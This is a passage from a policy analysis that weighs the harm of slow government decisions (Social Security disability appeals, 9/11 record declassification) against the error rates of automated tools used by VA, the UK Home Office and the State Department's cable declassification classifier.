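Claimants who eventually win usually get back pay for the benefits that built up while they waited. This makes up for most of the financial harm to someone who could live on savings or a partner's wages in the meantime. But Social Security pays no interest on back pay, as Autor and colleagues note. Suppose SSA owes someone $1,400 a month for 28 months, about the median wait for people who claimed in 2015 and appealed. The back pay is $39,200. If the claimant had borrowed $1,400 a month on a credit card at 20% interest, they would owe about $49,400, over $10,000 more than the back pay.

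Back pay can also arrive after the damage is done. Of the people who went bankrupt while waiting for an appeal, about 21,000 (44.6%) later won. Some would presumably have avoided bankruptcy if the money had come sooner. SSA's hearing offices also label cases in which the claimant is homeless or facing eviction, according to a later GAO report, also titled *Social Security Disability*. A lump sum two years later doesn't reverse an eviction, though the labels don't show how many of these claimants a faster decision would have kept in their homes.

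The same is true of medical care that someone went without. The law causes part of the wait for care by making people on Social Security disability benefits wait 24 months for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Faster claims software can't shorten that wait or the five-month wait for cash benefits, but Senator Andy Kim has introduced a bill to abolish the first and phase out the second, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Bill Would Cut Wait Times for Social Security Disability, Medicare Payments*.

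If an applicant dies, the family can continue the appeal and may collect the back pay. The money may help the family a good deal, but it comes too late for the applicant who needed it.

A day's wait does much more harm to some claimants than to others. A tool that speeds up only the straightforward claims could reduce the average wait but do little for people about to lose their homes. The agency would do more good by using the staff time the tool saves to move those people up the queue.

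### Records that stay closed

When a document is released 20 years late, there is no equivalent of back pay to make up for the delay. The harm is also harder to estimate than that of a late payment, because people who are refused a record usually don't know what it contains, and some of it may already be public.

The people affected include relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001. They have spent about a decade suing Saudi Arabia over its alleged role in the attacks, and hope that newly uncovered records will help them, according to ABC News' *25 years later, 9/11 victims hope newly uncovered records will help illuminate* (2026). A missing document could decide their case. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, said the secrecy system had left victims' families without closure. That is also a harm, though a court would have trouble putting a figure on it.

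Waiting also deprives historians and members of Congress of the chance to check what officials did while it still matters. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to promote access to national security records, received requests from both chambers to review particular records. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board said that keeping important 9/11 records secret for so long raised serious concerns about accountability and public trust. Those concerns are reasonable, but the board did not measure how much the secrecy had reduced trust.

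Excessive secrecy can also stop agencies from warning each other. At a panel in November 2025, board members discussed how it slows the sharing of intelligence about countries including China and Russia. This could be the most serious harm, but outsiders can hardly test it because the best examples would be secret. It also comes mainly from marking too many new documents secret, so clearing a backlog of 25-year-old files would do little to help analysts share warnings today.

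### The 9/11 Commission's briefings and interviews

Two small sets of records from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, show how long a release can take when there is very little to read. The commission went through three years of the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence summary, and wrote a 7,000-word synopsis of what the briefs said about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan. The transcripts of its interviews with senior officials run to more than 1,000 pages, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026).

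In 2004 the commission asked the National Archives to make its records as public as possible. But neither the commission nor the head of the Archives had the authority to declassify these records. In 2021 the board asked President Biden to give the synopsis priority, and he ordered agencies to review 9/11 records for release. One interview, with President Bush and Vice President Cheney, came out in redacted form in 2022. In February 2026 agencies were still reviewing the synopsis.

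That June the board tried again, asking President Trump in a letter for the synopsis and the records of interviews with five officials, including Condoleezza Rice, Bush's former national security adviser, and George Tenet, the former CIA director (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026). An interagency appeals panel was still reviewing them on 1 September, according to the board's post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). Ten days later, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the board linked to the synopsis in *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) and announced that the records it had pressed for were public.

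The CIA released 71 of the underlying briefing documents the same day. The board had chosen not to ask for the full set of briefings because it expected reviewing them to take a lot of work at several agencies. One of the released documents, from 1998, warned that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city", as Kinnard (2026) reported in *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida*.

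AI would not have gotten these records released sooner. A person can read 7,000 words in about half an hour and 1,000 pages in roughly a working week, but the synopsis stayed secret for some 22 years because nobody with the authority to release it had decided to. Even if software had marked the sensitive passages in 2004, the same officials would still have had to agree to the release. The release came on a major anniversary and less than three months after the letter to Trump, which also suggests that political attention mattered more than reading speed.

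The board presents the long delay in this case as a sign that declassification needs modernisation and more resources, but the case is poor evidence for that. The claim may well be true of the hundreds of millions of pages and emails that nobody has had time to review.

Some of the harm from the delay is permanent. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser and one of the five officials, died in 2015, so historians can no longer ask him about the interview. It is less clear how much the public lost, because the commission's report had already printed some of the briefings in 2004. The release may not help the families' lawsuit much, since the synopsis covers what American presidents learned about al-Qaeda and the families want records about Saudi Arabia. Two days after the release, Trump said he would look into their request, according to ABC News' *Trump says he'll consider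 releasing 9/11 records after families' request* (2026).

### Which harms have the best evidence

Someone weighing a tool's extra errors against the days it saves could put rough numbers on the first three of these harms, but not on the rest. They run from the best evidence to the weakest:

1. **Going without money that is owed.** This needs no study, because it follows from the date of payment.
2. **Less work and lower earnings later.** The near-random assignment of examiners makes this convincing for Social Security applicants, but it rests on one study of decisions from 2005 and probably applies only weakly to veterans.
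3. **Dying before payment.** The deaths are well counted, and longer waits lead to more of them even if waiting harms nobody's health. The uncertain part is how many of those people would have won.
4. **Bankruptcy and eviction.** Both happen to people who are waiting, and some of those people later turn out to have been entitled to benefits. Nobody can tell from the counts how often the wait was to blame.
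5. **Families, courts and historians going without records.** There are identifiable people who want particular documents, but the value of a document is usually unclear until it comes out.
6. **Illness or death caused by the wait itself.** This is plausible for people who can't afford treatment, but GAO's figures fit almost as well with no effect.
7. **Intelligence failures caused by too much secrecy.** The evidence is mostly the judgment of people who have worked inside the system.

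Ranking the harms by size might give a very different order. One attack that succeeded because an agency couldn't share a warning would do more harm than a great many late payments.

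## What automation has done to veterans' claims

VA has used claims software long enough to supply some of the figures needed to weigh a tool's extra errors against the days it saves. VA now decides disability claims much faster than it did in January 2025, and its inspector general has audited three of its automated systems. But VA also hired thousands of people and imposed overtime in the same years, and none of the audits compared software with staff on the same claims.

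### What the rater sees

In December 2021, VA began using Automated Decision Support in Boise, Idaho. The tool summarises the evidence in a veteran's file for the rater who decides the claim. VA first used it only for claims from veterans who already had a rating for high blood pressure and wanted a higher one. By January 2023, VA had added 56 diagnostic codes (the numbers it gives to medical conditions) and was using the tool in eight offices, according to the first of the VA inspector general's audits, *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023). The War Horse reports that the tool now covers more than 170 codes and is part of a $485 million contract with IBM.

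Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, gave Congress an example of what the tool does. VA presumes that military service caused certain illnesses if a Navy veteran came within 12 nautical miles of particular areas. The tool checks the veteran's service against that rule and shows the rater which requirements the veteran has met. Devlin said VA updates the tool every six to eight weeks, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*.

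How much time this saves depends on how much raters have to redo. Jason Anderson, a former rater in Boise, told The War Horse that the tool clearly increased the number of claims a rater could process but was "really hit or miss". Anderson often had to look for evidence it had missed or correct its errors. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester", according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told the same hearing that VA should pilot each tool to check that it makes the job easier, because correcting an AI's mistakes can make the job harder, U.S. Medicine reported.

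### Shorter waits and their possible causes

The average time the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took to decide a claim fell 43%, from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 in April 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. By that summer it was 77 days. The backlog was 264,717 claims on 20 January 2025 (VA, 2025) and had fallen by 74% by July 2026.

The backlog had been shrinking before then. In May 2025 Air Force Times reported that it had fallen by more than 200,000 in 18 months, mostly during President Biden's last year in office, which implies a backlog of about 400,000 in late 2023. It therefore fell by roughly 9,500 claims a month before January 2025 and by about 11,000 a month over the following year and a half. Because the pace was similar, it is hard to give the new leadership most of the credit. The software is easier to credit, because VA was already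 expanding it in 2023.

There are at least three other explanations for the shorter waits:

1. **Hiring.** VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. Anderson said the Boise office grew from 40 or 50 people in 2019 to about 170. New raters take time to train, so much of the benefit could have arrived in 2025.
2. **Overtime.** VA ended compulsory overtime for most processors in July 2024, according to *VA Dropping Mandatory Overtime for Most Claims Processors* (2024), a Military.com article. It brought it back from May to October 2025 and again from December, at 25 hours a month. For someone on a 40-hour week, that is about 14% more work.
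3. **A passing surge.** The PACT Act brought in a wave of claims while the pandemic was still delaying medical exams. VA's average counts the claims it finishes, so it stays high while staff clear the old ones and falls once those have gone.

Any of these could be large enough. VA completes about 4.5 million claims in 18 months, so finishing an extra 195,000 old claims takes only about 4% more work. Overtime alone could supply the extra work, and so could a tool that saved each rater 20 minutes a day.

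Some of the timing suggests that overtime isn't the full explanation. VA set a monthly record of 256,178 claims in April 2025, the month before mandatory overtime returned, although staff could still volunteer for extra hours. The surge can't be the full explanation either, because VA was still completing more than 3 million claims a year in 2026 and new ones were probably arriving almost as fast.

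Budzinski also said VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. If so, the remaining examiners were each completing more claims. The software may have helped, but so may longer hours and the growing experience of people hired in 2023. VA also runs a national queue that moves work from overloaded offices to quieter ones, and Devlin told Congress the queue was being modernised, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

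Separating these causes would require comparing the automated claims with similar claims that VA decided without the tool over the same months. In 2022 a VA technology official told the inspector general's auditors that staff couldn't yet tell how automation had affected waiting times, and that any improvement might come from VA giving the automated claims priority. The auditors recommended that VA compare the speed of automated and traditional processing, and the inspector general's office closed that recommendation in December 2025. The figures VA officials gave Congress in April 2026 were still before-and-after averages.

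VA added conditions to the tool in stages, so it could make a fairly good comparison from its own records by checking whether waits fell faster for newly added conditions than for those not yet added. Simply comparing automated claims with the rest would make the tool look more effective than it is, because it passes many of the harder cases to staff.

The second step in the case for using AI now, that the tools shorten the wait, is therefore plausible but unproven. About 80% of pending claims are in evidence gathering, and the tool does part of that work. A former rater who criticises the tool also says it sped things up. But nobody has shown publicly how many of the 64 days saved are due to the tool.

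### 94% of issues, 83% of claims

VA officials and their critics also disagree about accuracy, partly because officials count individual medical issues and critics count whole claims, which can cover several issues. At a hearing in April 2026, Devlin said VA's accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy answered that VA got only 83.31% of whole claims right.

Both figures fit a claim with about three issues, because 0.94 cubed is about 0.83. VA's exact figures give an average of 2.96 issues per claim if mistakes are unrelated, and a higher average if mistakes tend to fall in the same claims.

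Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended counting by issue because it shows managers which kinds of decision go wrong. A whole-claim score is the same whether a claim with ten issues has one mistake or ten. That is a good reason for VA to collect the issue figure, but the whole-claim figure is more useful to a veteran who wants to know whether a decision needs checking. The two figures differ most for people with many conditions. On the same assumption, a veteran claiming for ten has only a 54% chance of an entirely correct decision.

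Whether accuracy has improved depends on the starting date. Issue accuracy was around 97% in spring 2022, fell to 90% by the end of the Biden administration and has since recovered to 94%. With three issues per claim, about 91%, 73% and 83% of claims would be decided without error. VA's press secretary compares today's figure with the low point, while critics can point out that it is still below the 2022 level.

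VA was expanding the tool both while accuracy fell and while it rose, so the accuracy trend is weak evidence for or against the tool. Some people told The War Horse that accuracy fell because thousands of new processors needed training. If they are right, accuracy would have recovered as the processors learned the job, even without better software.

### The blood pressure audit

In the 2023 audit of the tool, auditors reviewed two samples of 30 decisions each from the 183 blood pressure claims that the project completed between December 2021 and September 2022. They found that 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) were wrong.

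The software left blood pressure readings and medications out of its summaries and got some readings wrong. It failed to recognise duplicate evidence and did not search all of VA's health record systems. It gave too little context, so a rater might not know that a high reading came from an emergency room visit. Raters had to search the file themselves to be sure, which used up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

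But the auditors mainly blamed the wrong decisions on the project's written instructions to raters, which differed from VA's manual on how to work out a veteran's usual blood pressure and on when there was enough evidence to skip a medical exam. Raters following them without the software would probably have made many of the same mistakes. The audit also had no matching sample of claims decided without the tool, so we can't tell from the 27% figure whether the tool made raters less accurate.

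VA's own reviewers had missed the problem. They reported 100% accuracy for summaries that the auditors found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. VA had reviewed only three of the project's 183 decisions for quality. The 94% accuracy figure also comes from VA's internal reviewers, which is a reason for some caution. But as one of the project's leaders suggested, reviewers who normally check raters' decisions may be better at that than at checking software.

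VA told The War Horse that it had since improved the tool, and the inspector general signed off on its progress in December 2025. The 27% figure therefore describes an early prototype. Repeating the audit across the 170 codes the tool now covers would give a more useful number.

### Burial benefits

VA uses a separate system, pension automation, for benefits paid after a veteran dies. It can decide a claim without a person. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* sampled 150 death benefit claims that the system completed between January 2023 and March 2024, and estimated that 83% contained an error and 16% led to an underpayment.

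Most of the errors were in claims for the cost of transporting the veteran's remains. The automated system mishandled 79% of these claims, but it handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly. It had no rules for processing transportation claims properly, and VA's manual contained contradictory instructions about them.

In one case, a surviving spouse ticked "no" for transport costs but attached a funeral receipt that listed $735 for them, according to MeriTalk. The software paid the burial and plot allowances without sending the claim to staff, who would probably have noticed the mistake when they read the receipt. In other cases, the software denied transport claims that it should have sent to them.

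Devlin told Congress that "the automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". That may be true of Automated Decision Support, but the burial system denied some people money without anyone looking at their claims.

The auditors estimated about $1.9 million in underpayments across 2,000 claims. The average loss of $950 was fairly small, though it is a lot to someone who has just paid for a funeral. By September 2025 the inspector general had closed both of the audit's recommendations, one to make the manual consistent and one to make the software follow it. The main advantage of this kind of software over a large staff is that correcting a rule fixes the mistake for every later claim. Still, VA took until 2025 to fix a fault that affected nearly four in five transport claims.

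### Survivors' claims

Similar software grants some survivors' claims. For its April 2026 review, the VA Office of Inspector General sampled 160 of the about 8,100 claims the system granted in one year. The auditors drew half of the sample from claims involving high blood pressure as a cause of death, because early testing had suggested more mistakes there, and weighted the results to correct for this.

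Nearly all 8,100 decisions had a legal or procedural defect, but in most the evidence supported the grant. All 160 sampled decisions failed to list the evidence as the rules required, typically naming only the death certificate. Most letters also left out "favorable findings", the facts that VA has accepted in the survivor's favour. If VA later reopens the case, its staff generally have to stick to these findings.

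Other defects were trivial. About 6,500 decisions came with an internal sheet that listed items in the wrong order. VA's manual also required a long explanation of each grant, which the software did not write. Human staff often didn't write one either, and VA dropped the requirement for everyone after the auditors raised the issue.

Only nine of the 160 decisions led to a wrong payment. From these, the inspector general cautiously reported that "at least 2 percent" of all decisions led to wrong payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The auditors' best estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5% (with a margin of error from 1.5% to nearly 9%), and $6.7 million. That averages about $16,000 too much or too little per affected survivor.

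The system could grant a claim but not deny one. Its mistakes included paying people who did not qualify, starting payments on the wrong date and leaving out money for a survivor's care. The audit covered only grants, so it does not show how many qualifying families staff refused when the software left the claims to them.

This design shifts the risk from claimants to taxpayers, and the survivors of a veteran who qualified can get a decision sooner. After the audit, Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Task & Purpose that he still supported faster, rules-based processing, provided human oversight was strong enough to catch errors.

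The system's effect on speed is harder to measure. VA cut its pending survivors' claims from 29,299 to 9,349 between January 2025 and March 2026, according to GovCIO, but it had also given those claims priority. In the year the auditors studied, the software made about 32 fully automatic grants per working day. By May 2025, VA said that staff, helped by better automation, were handling more than 1,000 survivors' payments or adjustments a day. The two numbers count different things in different years, but fully automatic grants appear to have been a small part of the work.

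The most worrying finding was that VA left a known defect in place for years. A VA analyst reported in April 2020 that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and auditors still found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. VA also checked automated decisions against a less demanding list than it used for staff decisions. It told the inspector general that the automated decisions complied with the law, although its own pension staff had agreed with the auditors' findings of error. It promised fuller letters by the end of October 2026.

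### Errors made by people

These rates look less bad beside an audit of human work. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) covered cases in which VA proposed to reduce or stop a veteran's payments. From a sample of 229, the auditors estimated that claims processors made at least one error in 34% of 27,100 cases.

In one case, staff cut a veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100% to 10% because they had found a mistake in an earlier decision, but they wrote to the veteran that the condition had improved. Since the veteran never got the real reason, VA had no right to make the cut yet, and by the end of 2025 it had underpaid the veteran by about $26,600. In another case, someone cancelled the electronic record that was tracking a proposed cut for a veteran with lung cancer, so nobody made a final decision and VA overpaid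 about $43,000 in 16 months.

The audits give these results:

| Type of claim | Who decided | Sample | Any error | Error affecting payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for blood pressure | Raters using a summary | 60 | 27% (wrong decisions only) | Not estimated |
| Burial and related costs | Software | 150 | 83% | 16% |
| Survivors' benefit | Software, grants only | 160 | Nearly 100% | About 5% |
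| Cuts to disability payments | Claims processors | 229 | 34% | About 15% |

In the last two rows, the software for survivors' claims did about three times as badly as the staff who cut payments if every defect is counted, but the staff did about three times as badly as the software if only errors that changed a payment are counted.

Neither comparison is fair. The survivors' system kept only claims that passed all its rules, which are likely the easy ones. A proposed cut can depend on whether a disease has improved, and staff must follow a strict sequence of notices and deadlines. The auditors also applied different rules to each kind of case. A fair test would give people and software the same survivors' claims without showing either the other's answers.

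The audit of payment cuts still weakens the assumption that keeping software out protects claimants. In two of four recommendations, the inspector general called for more standardisation or automation: ready-made letters for these cases, and an automated report to find proposed cuts that nobody had finished processing.

A human signature does not always mean that somebody has checked the work. VA OIG (2025) looked into a senior employee in Philadelphia who was authorising claims unusually fast. A district director said it was "not physically possible" to approve so many and do the job properly. The office's head replied that the employee mostly handled simple claims that a supervisor had already screened. If decision-support software produces summaries that look complete, staff could be more tempted to approve claims quickly, and testing only the software's accuracy would not reveal that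 risk.

Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment*, reports an inspector general's finding that VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 cases between June 2024 and May 2025. The count can't be converted into an error rate without the total number of cases, and it doesn't show whether raters had relied on software.

### What reporters found in 2026

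Two press investigations criticised the drive for speed. In August, Katz reported for NOTUS that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which VA takes a second look at a decision, had doubled since Trump took office. VA responds to such complaints by saying that the share of decisions veterans appeal has stayed at about 11%.

If VA makes more decisions, the number of appeals rises even if the appeal rate stays at 11%. The queue grows further if VA moves staff from reviewing appeals to making first decisions. The 77-day average doesn't include the time veterans spend waiting on appeals. Elizabeth Curda of GAO told The War Horse that appeals have historically tended to rise as the claims backlog falls, and compared the pattern to Whac-a-Mole.

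In November, Hogan reported for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism that VA employees blamed the automated tool for mistakes that can delay benefits or lead VA to deny them. According to the headline, errors had soared, while VA's published accuracy had risen since early 2025. The number of errors can grow even as the error rate falls if VA decides enough extra claims. Employees are well placed to see how the tool fails, but each sees only a small part of VA's work, so their accounts are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes occur than of how common they are.

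People can also easily blame Automated Decision Support for mistakes that have another source. Representative Maxine Dexter gave Congress a VA decision that cited Google on whether a veteran could work and then quoted text that looked AI-generated. The tool's output lists evidence from the veteran's records and doesn't resemble that passage. Someone at VA may have pasted in a search result.

Pressure to work faster can cause errors even without software. The Board of Veterans' Appeals raised its top lawyers' quota from three draft decisions a week to four. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left in January 2026 partly because of higher quotas, expected tired colleagues to miss evidence in files that can contain thousands of items. VA said the quota reflected what its most experienced lawyers could do.

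Older software has caused long waits too. U.S. Medicine reports that VA is preparing to settle a lawsuit over a tracking system that closed appeals by mistake without telling the veterans, many of whom may have thought for years that their appeals were still pending. As many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025 could reopen. VA would check 28,558 files itself, and nearly 65,000 more people could ask for a review.

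### A language model in asylum cases

These audits offer little evidence about language models. A closer comparison comes from the UK Home Office, which in 2025 published an evaluation of a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases.

The summaries saved officials about 23 minutes a case. But the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Fewer than half of the officials surveyed said the tool gave them the correct information.

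Over a hundred cases, that comes to about 38 hours saved and nine summaries that nobody should use. In ordinary work, an official would not know which nine. Reading every transcript in full would find them but use up the time saved. References to the transcript let an official check the most important passages more quickly, but they don't reveal what the summary left out, which in an asylum case could be the threat that the person fled.

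Language models have improved considerably since that pilot, so the figure for a current model is probably below 9%. The pilot also used one interview, whereas VA's files contain hundreds or thousands of pages of medical records. To measure time saved and mistakes, VA could run a trial in which some raters work from a model's summary and others from the full file, then compare their decisions on the same claims.

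## What machine review has done for secret and unread records

Unlike VA, the US State Department has compared people and software by having both review the same documents. It did so because its reviewers were about to fall far behind. In 2023 they could review at most eight million pages a year, or just over a terabyte of data, according to Charlston's article for the American Historical Association. The Clinton presidential library holds roughly 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library 80 and the Obama library 250. Reviewing all of these records at State's pace would take around 300 years, although State only has to review part of them.

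The National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records, not all of them secret, to its permanent collection in 2024, according to Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last*.

Classified email will add far more. Gio Altamirano Rayo, then State's chief data scientist, said that the number of classified emails doubles every two years and reached 12 million in 2018, according to the transcript of OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). The scale on the department's chart stops at 3 million a year, so the 12 million figure is doubtful. Either number would overwhelm a team that reviews about 100,000 cables a year.

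### How the cable classifier works

Cables are the formal messages that pass between Washington and US embassies. Reviewers used to open each one and click to declassify it or keep it secret. Eric Stein, who oversaw the work, told the committee that 98% to 99% of the cables they reviewed ended up declassified. He had wondered why the department spent so much effort on the review. State tried software on cables first because they share a format and reviewers had already made decisions on several years of them.

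The work went like this:

1. Data scientists trained a classifier on cables from 1995 and 1996, using the decisions reviewers had made about them in 2020 and 2021.
2. The classifier gives each new cable a score from 0 to 1. A low score means the cable resembles ones that reviewers released, and a high score means it resembles ones they kept secret.
3. Staff choose two cut-offs. In the main test, cables below 0.01 went into a release pile and cables above 0.90 into a secrecy pile. Everything in between went to people.
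4. The team ran the classifier on 78,023 cables from 1997 and compared the results with what human reviewers had decided.
5. In March 2023 reviewers read a sample of cables from 1998. The team retrained the classifier on those decisions, because topics and present-day sensitivities change.
6. The classifier then scored all 121,536 cables from 1998 in about 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 to people.

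Early runs matched the reviewers only 50% to 60% of the time, Stein said, and some of the odd results came from badly structured data rather than anything in the cables.

Cables go in the release pile only if they score in the bottom hundredth of the scale, but they go in the secrecy pile if they score anywhere in the top tenth. The State Department would rather keep a harmless cable secret for longer than release a dangerous one, much like the drug regulators Grabowski described.

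### What 99.29% means

In the 1997 test, the classifier matched reviewers on 99.29% of its release decisions and 81.43% of its decisions to keep a cable secret. The counts come from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023):

| Pile | Cables | Same as reviewers | Different from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 (0.71%) |
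| Continued secrecy | 883 | 719 | 164 (18.57%) |
| Left to people | 28,433 | | |

The 99.29% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every cable is harmless. Releasing all of them unread would have been right 96.53% of the time. The share of secrets the classifier missed is a more useful measure. Reviewers withheld 3.47% of the cables, or about 2,700, and the classifier put 346 of those, about one in eight, in the release pile.

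Still, the classifier did some useful sorting. About one cable in 29 was secret across the whole set, compared with one in 141 in the release pile.

At the same rate, about 520 of the 72,891 cables from 1998 would be wrongly released if nobody checked, and about 265 of the 1,427 in the other group would be needlessly kept secret.

At State, people review every cable in the secrecy pile. For the release pile, they rely on a sample and on extra searches for highly classified or sensitive material. The department flagged 3,014 cables from 1998 for quality control, or about 4% of those the classifier had sorted. A random 4% sample would catch about 21 of the 520 mistakes, which is enough to show that a whole batch has gone wrong but would miss most of the individual errors. Checking the cables that scored closest to the release cut-off would probably find more.

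Every mistake also counts the same in this total, though wrongly releasing a cable that names a living informant could do far more harm than releasing one that contains only a rude remark about a foreign minister.

At the committee meeting, Baron, who supports the project, pointed out that software with 98% accuracy makes 20,000 errors in a million documents. Baron asked what Stein would tell a deputy secretary when one of those errors became the day's story in the Washington Post. Stein said that people make mistakes too and asked whether the department should just release nothing, then admitted to not having a great answer.

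Stein's question fairly answers anyone who demands perfection, but State has options between releasing nothing and accepting the present error rate. It can tighten the release cut-off, which sends more cables to people, or check a bigger sample. Both take staff time, and the decision will matter more as the volume grows. If the rates stay the same, about 2,800 secrets would end up in the release pile in 2030, when State will have 650,000 cables to review.

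### Inherited overclassification

All these figures count the classifier as right when it agrees with earlier reviewers. Stein said the team had assumed that the human reviews from 1995 and 1996 were "perfect", and called that a risk. If reviewers habitually withheld harmless cables about some country, the classifier will have learned to do the same, and the test will have counted each of those decisions as correct. The 81.43% therefore doesn't measure how much of the secrecy was needless.

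Having people check every cable in the secrecy pile helps less than it seems to, because they may share the original reviewers' habits. On the other hand, some of the 346 apparent wrongful releases may be harmless cables that the reviewers should have released.

A second team could find out by reading the 510 cables on which the classifier and the reviewers differed, without knowing which decision came from which. That is well under 1% of a year's work. The team would also need a sample of cables that both had marked to stay secret, since shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements. Charlston wrote that the software was already drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors, so State may have done some of this informally. But in its presentations on the pilot, the department doesn't report how often two reviewers agree about the same cable, which is the human baseline for this job.

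History Lab (2025), a research project with a large database of declassified records, trains classifiers on what the government released and withheld, partly to look for patterns of overclassification. It reports 93% accuracy in predicting classification. That figure isn't comparable with State's 99.29%, because accuracy depends heavily on what share of the documents are secret.

Appeals could also help correct the software's mistakes. Harper, then at the National Security Archive, asked Stein whether the department's FOIA software would learn from decisions that requesters had successfully challenged. Stein said it didn't yet, but called this a great idea. However, appeals would only correct for records that someone had cared enough to contest.

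### Labour, cost and use since 2023

Charlston put the labour saved on cables at over 60%, even after counting the data scientists' time. The system cost $400,000 to develop and saved Stein's office about half a year's work, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*. The partnership ran the course where Stein got the idea, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success, but the reported cost is low. State's FOIA operation costs $65 million a year and has 267 full-time staff, or about $243,000 per person. If declassification reviewers cost about the same, developing the classifier cost less than employing two of them for a year, though retraining it every year adds to the bill.

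The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the pilot had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and that people had 80% less to review. By then, State had started posting the declassified cables on its FOIA website. In May 2026, Kootz, who gave that presentation, still described the tools as in use.

State could nearly keep up with its existing staff at an 80% reduction, but not at 60%. With 650,000 cables in 2030, the roughly 60% rate from the 1998 review would leave about 250,000 for people to decide. An 80% reduction would leave 130,000, not far above the roughly 100,000 they were handling in 2023. But the 2024 presentation gives no error rate for the 80% figure, which could have come from a better classifier or from looser cut-offs.

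Even so, this is better evidence than anything available on VA's tools. State finished the 1998 review "in record time", and the time saved was on a whole year's review rather than one task within it. Readers also benefited from a simpler change. State now publishes cables itself, because moving records to the National Archives adds to the wait.

### Email, paper and other agencies' secrets

Cables were the easiest records to start with. Stein expected the classifier to fail on an email with two or three kinds of attachment. Paper is even harder because someone has to scan it first, which Charlston calls expensive and problematic. In 2024 State was still piloting the approach on other files, and Federal News Network reported that the department was considering using it on email.

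Stein blamed the classifier's trouble with other agencies' secrets on a shortage of training examples. Email could make this worse, because software that learned to refer any message with an outside address would send other agencies many messages unnecessarily.

A project at the University of Maryland takes a different approach. The Defense Department sponsors it, and the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) runs it. The laboratory cites a declassification backlog of 71 million documents. Instead of giving each document a single score, its design has one model for each rule in the department's declassification guides. ARLIS (2024) sets out the order of the checks:

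1. Look for classification markings, such as those on nuclear weapons information.
2. Look for information that belongs to other agencies, and refer it to them.
3. Look for nuclear and intelligence information that nobody marked.
4. For rules that depend on context, show the passage to a reviewer with an explanation of why the software picked it out.
5. Apply the simplest rules automatically, such as those that turn on a single keyword.

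In a demonstration, one rule searched for Agent Orange or napalm and another for neutral countries in the Vietnam War. The hard part is telling from context what a word means. In Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification*, J.D. Smith, a Defense Department records official, gave the example of "kiloton", which could refer to grain in an agriculture document but also appear in a document about nuclear weapons. Smith said models could now learn the difference.

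This design has a clear advantage over State's because reviewers can see which rule caused a passage to be highlighted and dispute it, and the team can replace that rule's model without changing the others. The laboratory also proposed running its models on cables that State's classifier can't place, so that the reviewer who gets them has somewhere to start. But a guide can be overcautious too, and the software then applies the excess caution to every document.

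There is less evidence for ARLIS's tools than for machine review of cables. ARLIS demonstrated them on unclassified data and gave no accuracy figures. It acknowledged that some rules will always need human review, and that finding another agency's secrets requires models trained on that agency's data.

Better software cannot make an agency agree to a release, as Harper points out in a newsletter for the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Harper also criticises the release of records on the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, had cited it as a success for AI, but it exposed hundreds of Social Security numbers. The National Archives already had software that could black out such numbers automatically. The episode shows the danger of rushing, but people also suffered because nobody used that software properly.

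Similar software is moving into the marking of new documents. The Air Force has a project to digitise hundreds of its classification guides, and according to Harper the eventual goal is for it to make "classification decisions on its own". In November 2026 the Defense Department was introducing a system to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). That month the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a briefing from the Air Force and ARLIS on an Automated Classification Management Environment, according to its post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*. Tools like these could reduce overclassification more than any reviewer could 25 years later if their rules are narrow, but with broad rules they could classify documents needlessly faster than people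 ever did.

### Blacking out FOIA records

In 2023 Stein said software could black out names and email addresses well but couldn't yet apply the FOIA exemptions that require judgment.

Agencies are now going further. Yildirim, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the Interior Department is using tools from Microsoft and the Justice Department is using tools from Veritone, in addition to the Google tool that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring. The Department of Health and Human Services is building its own, called FRED. Employees still review what the software recommends. Cuillier, the Florida researcher, warned that the software could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

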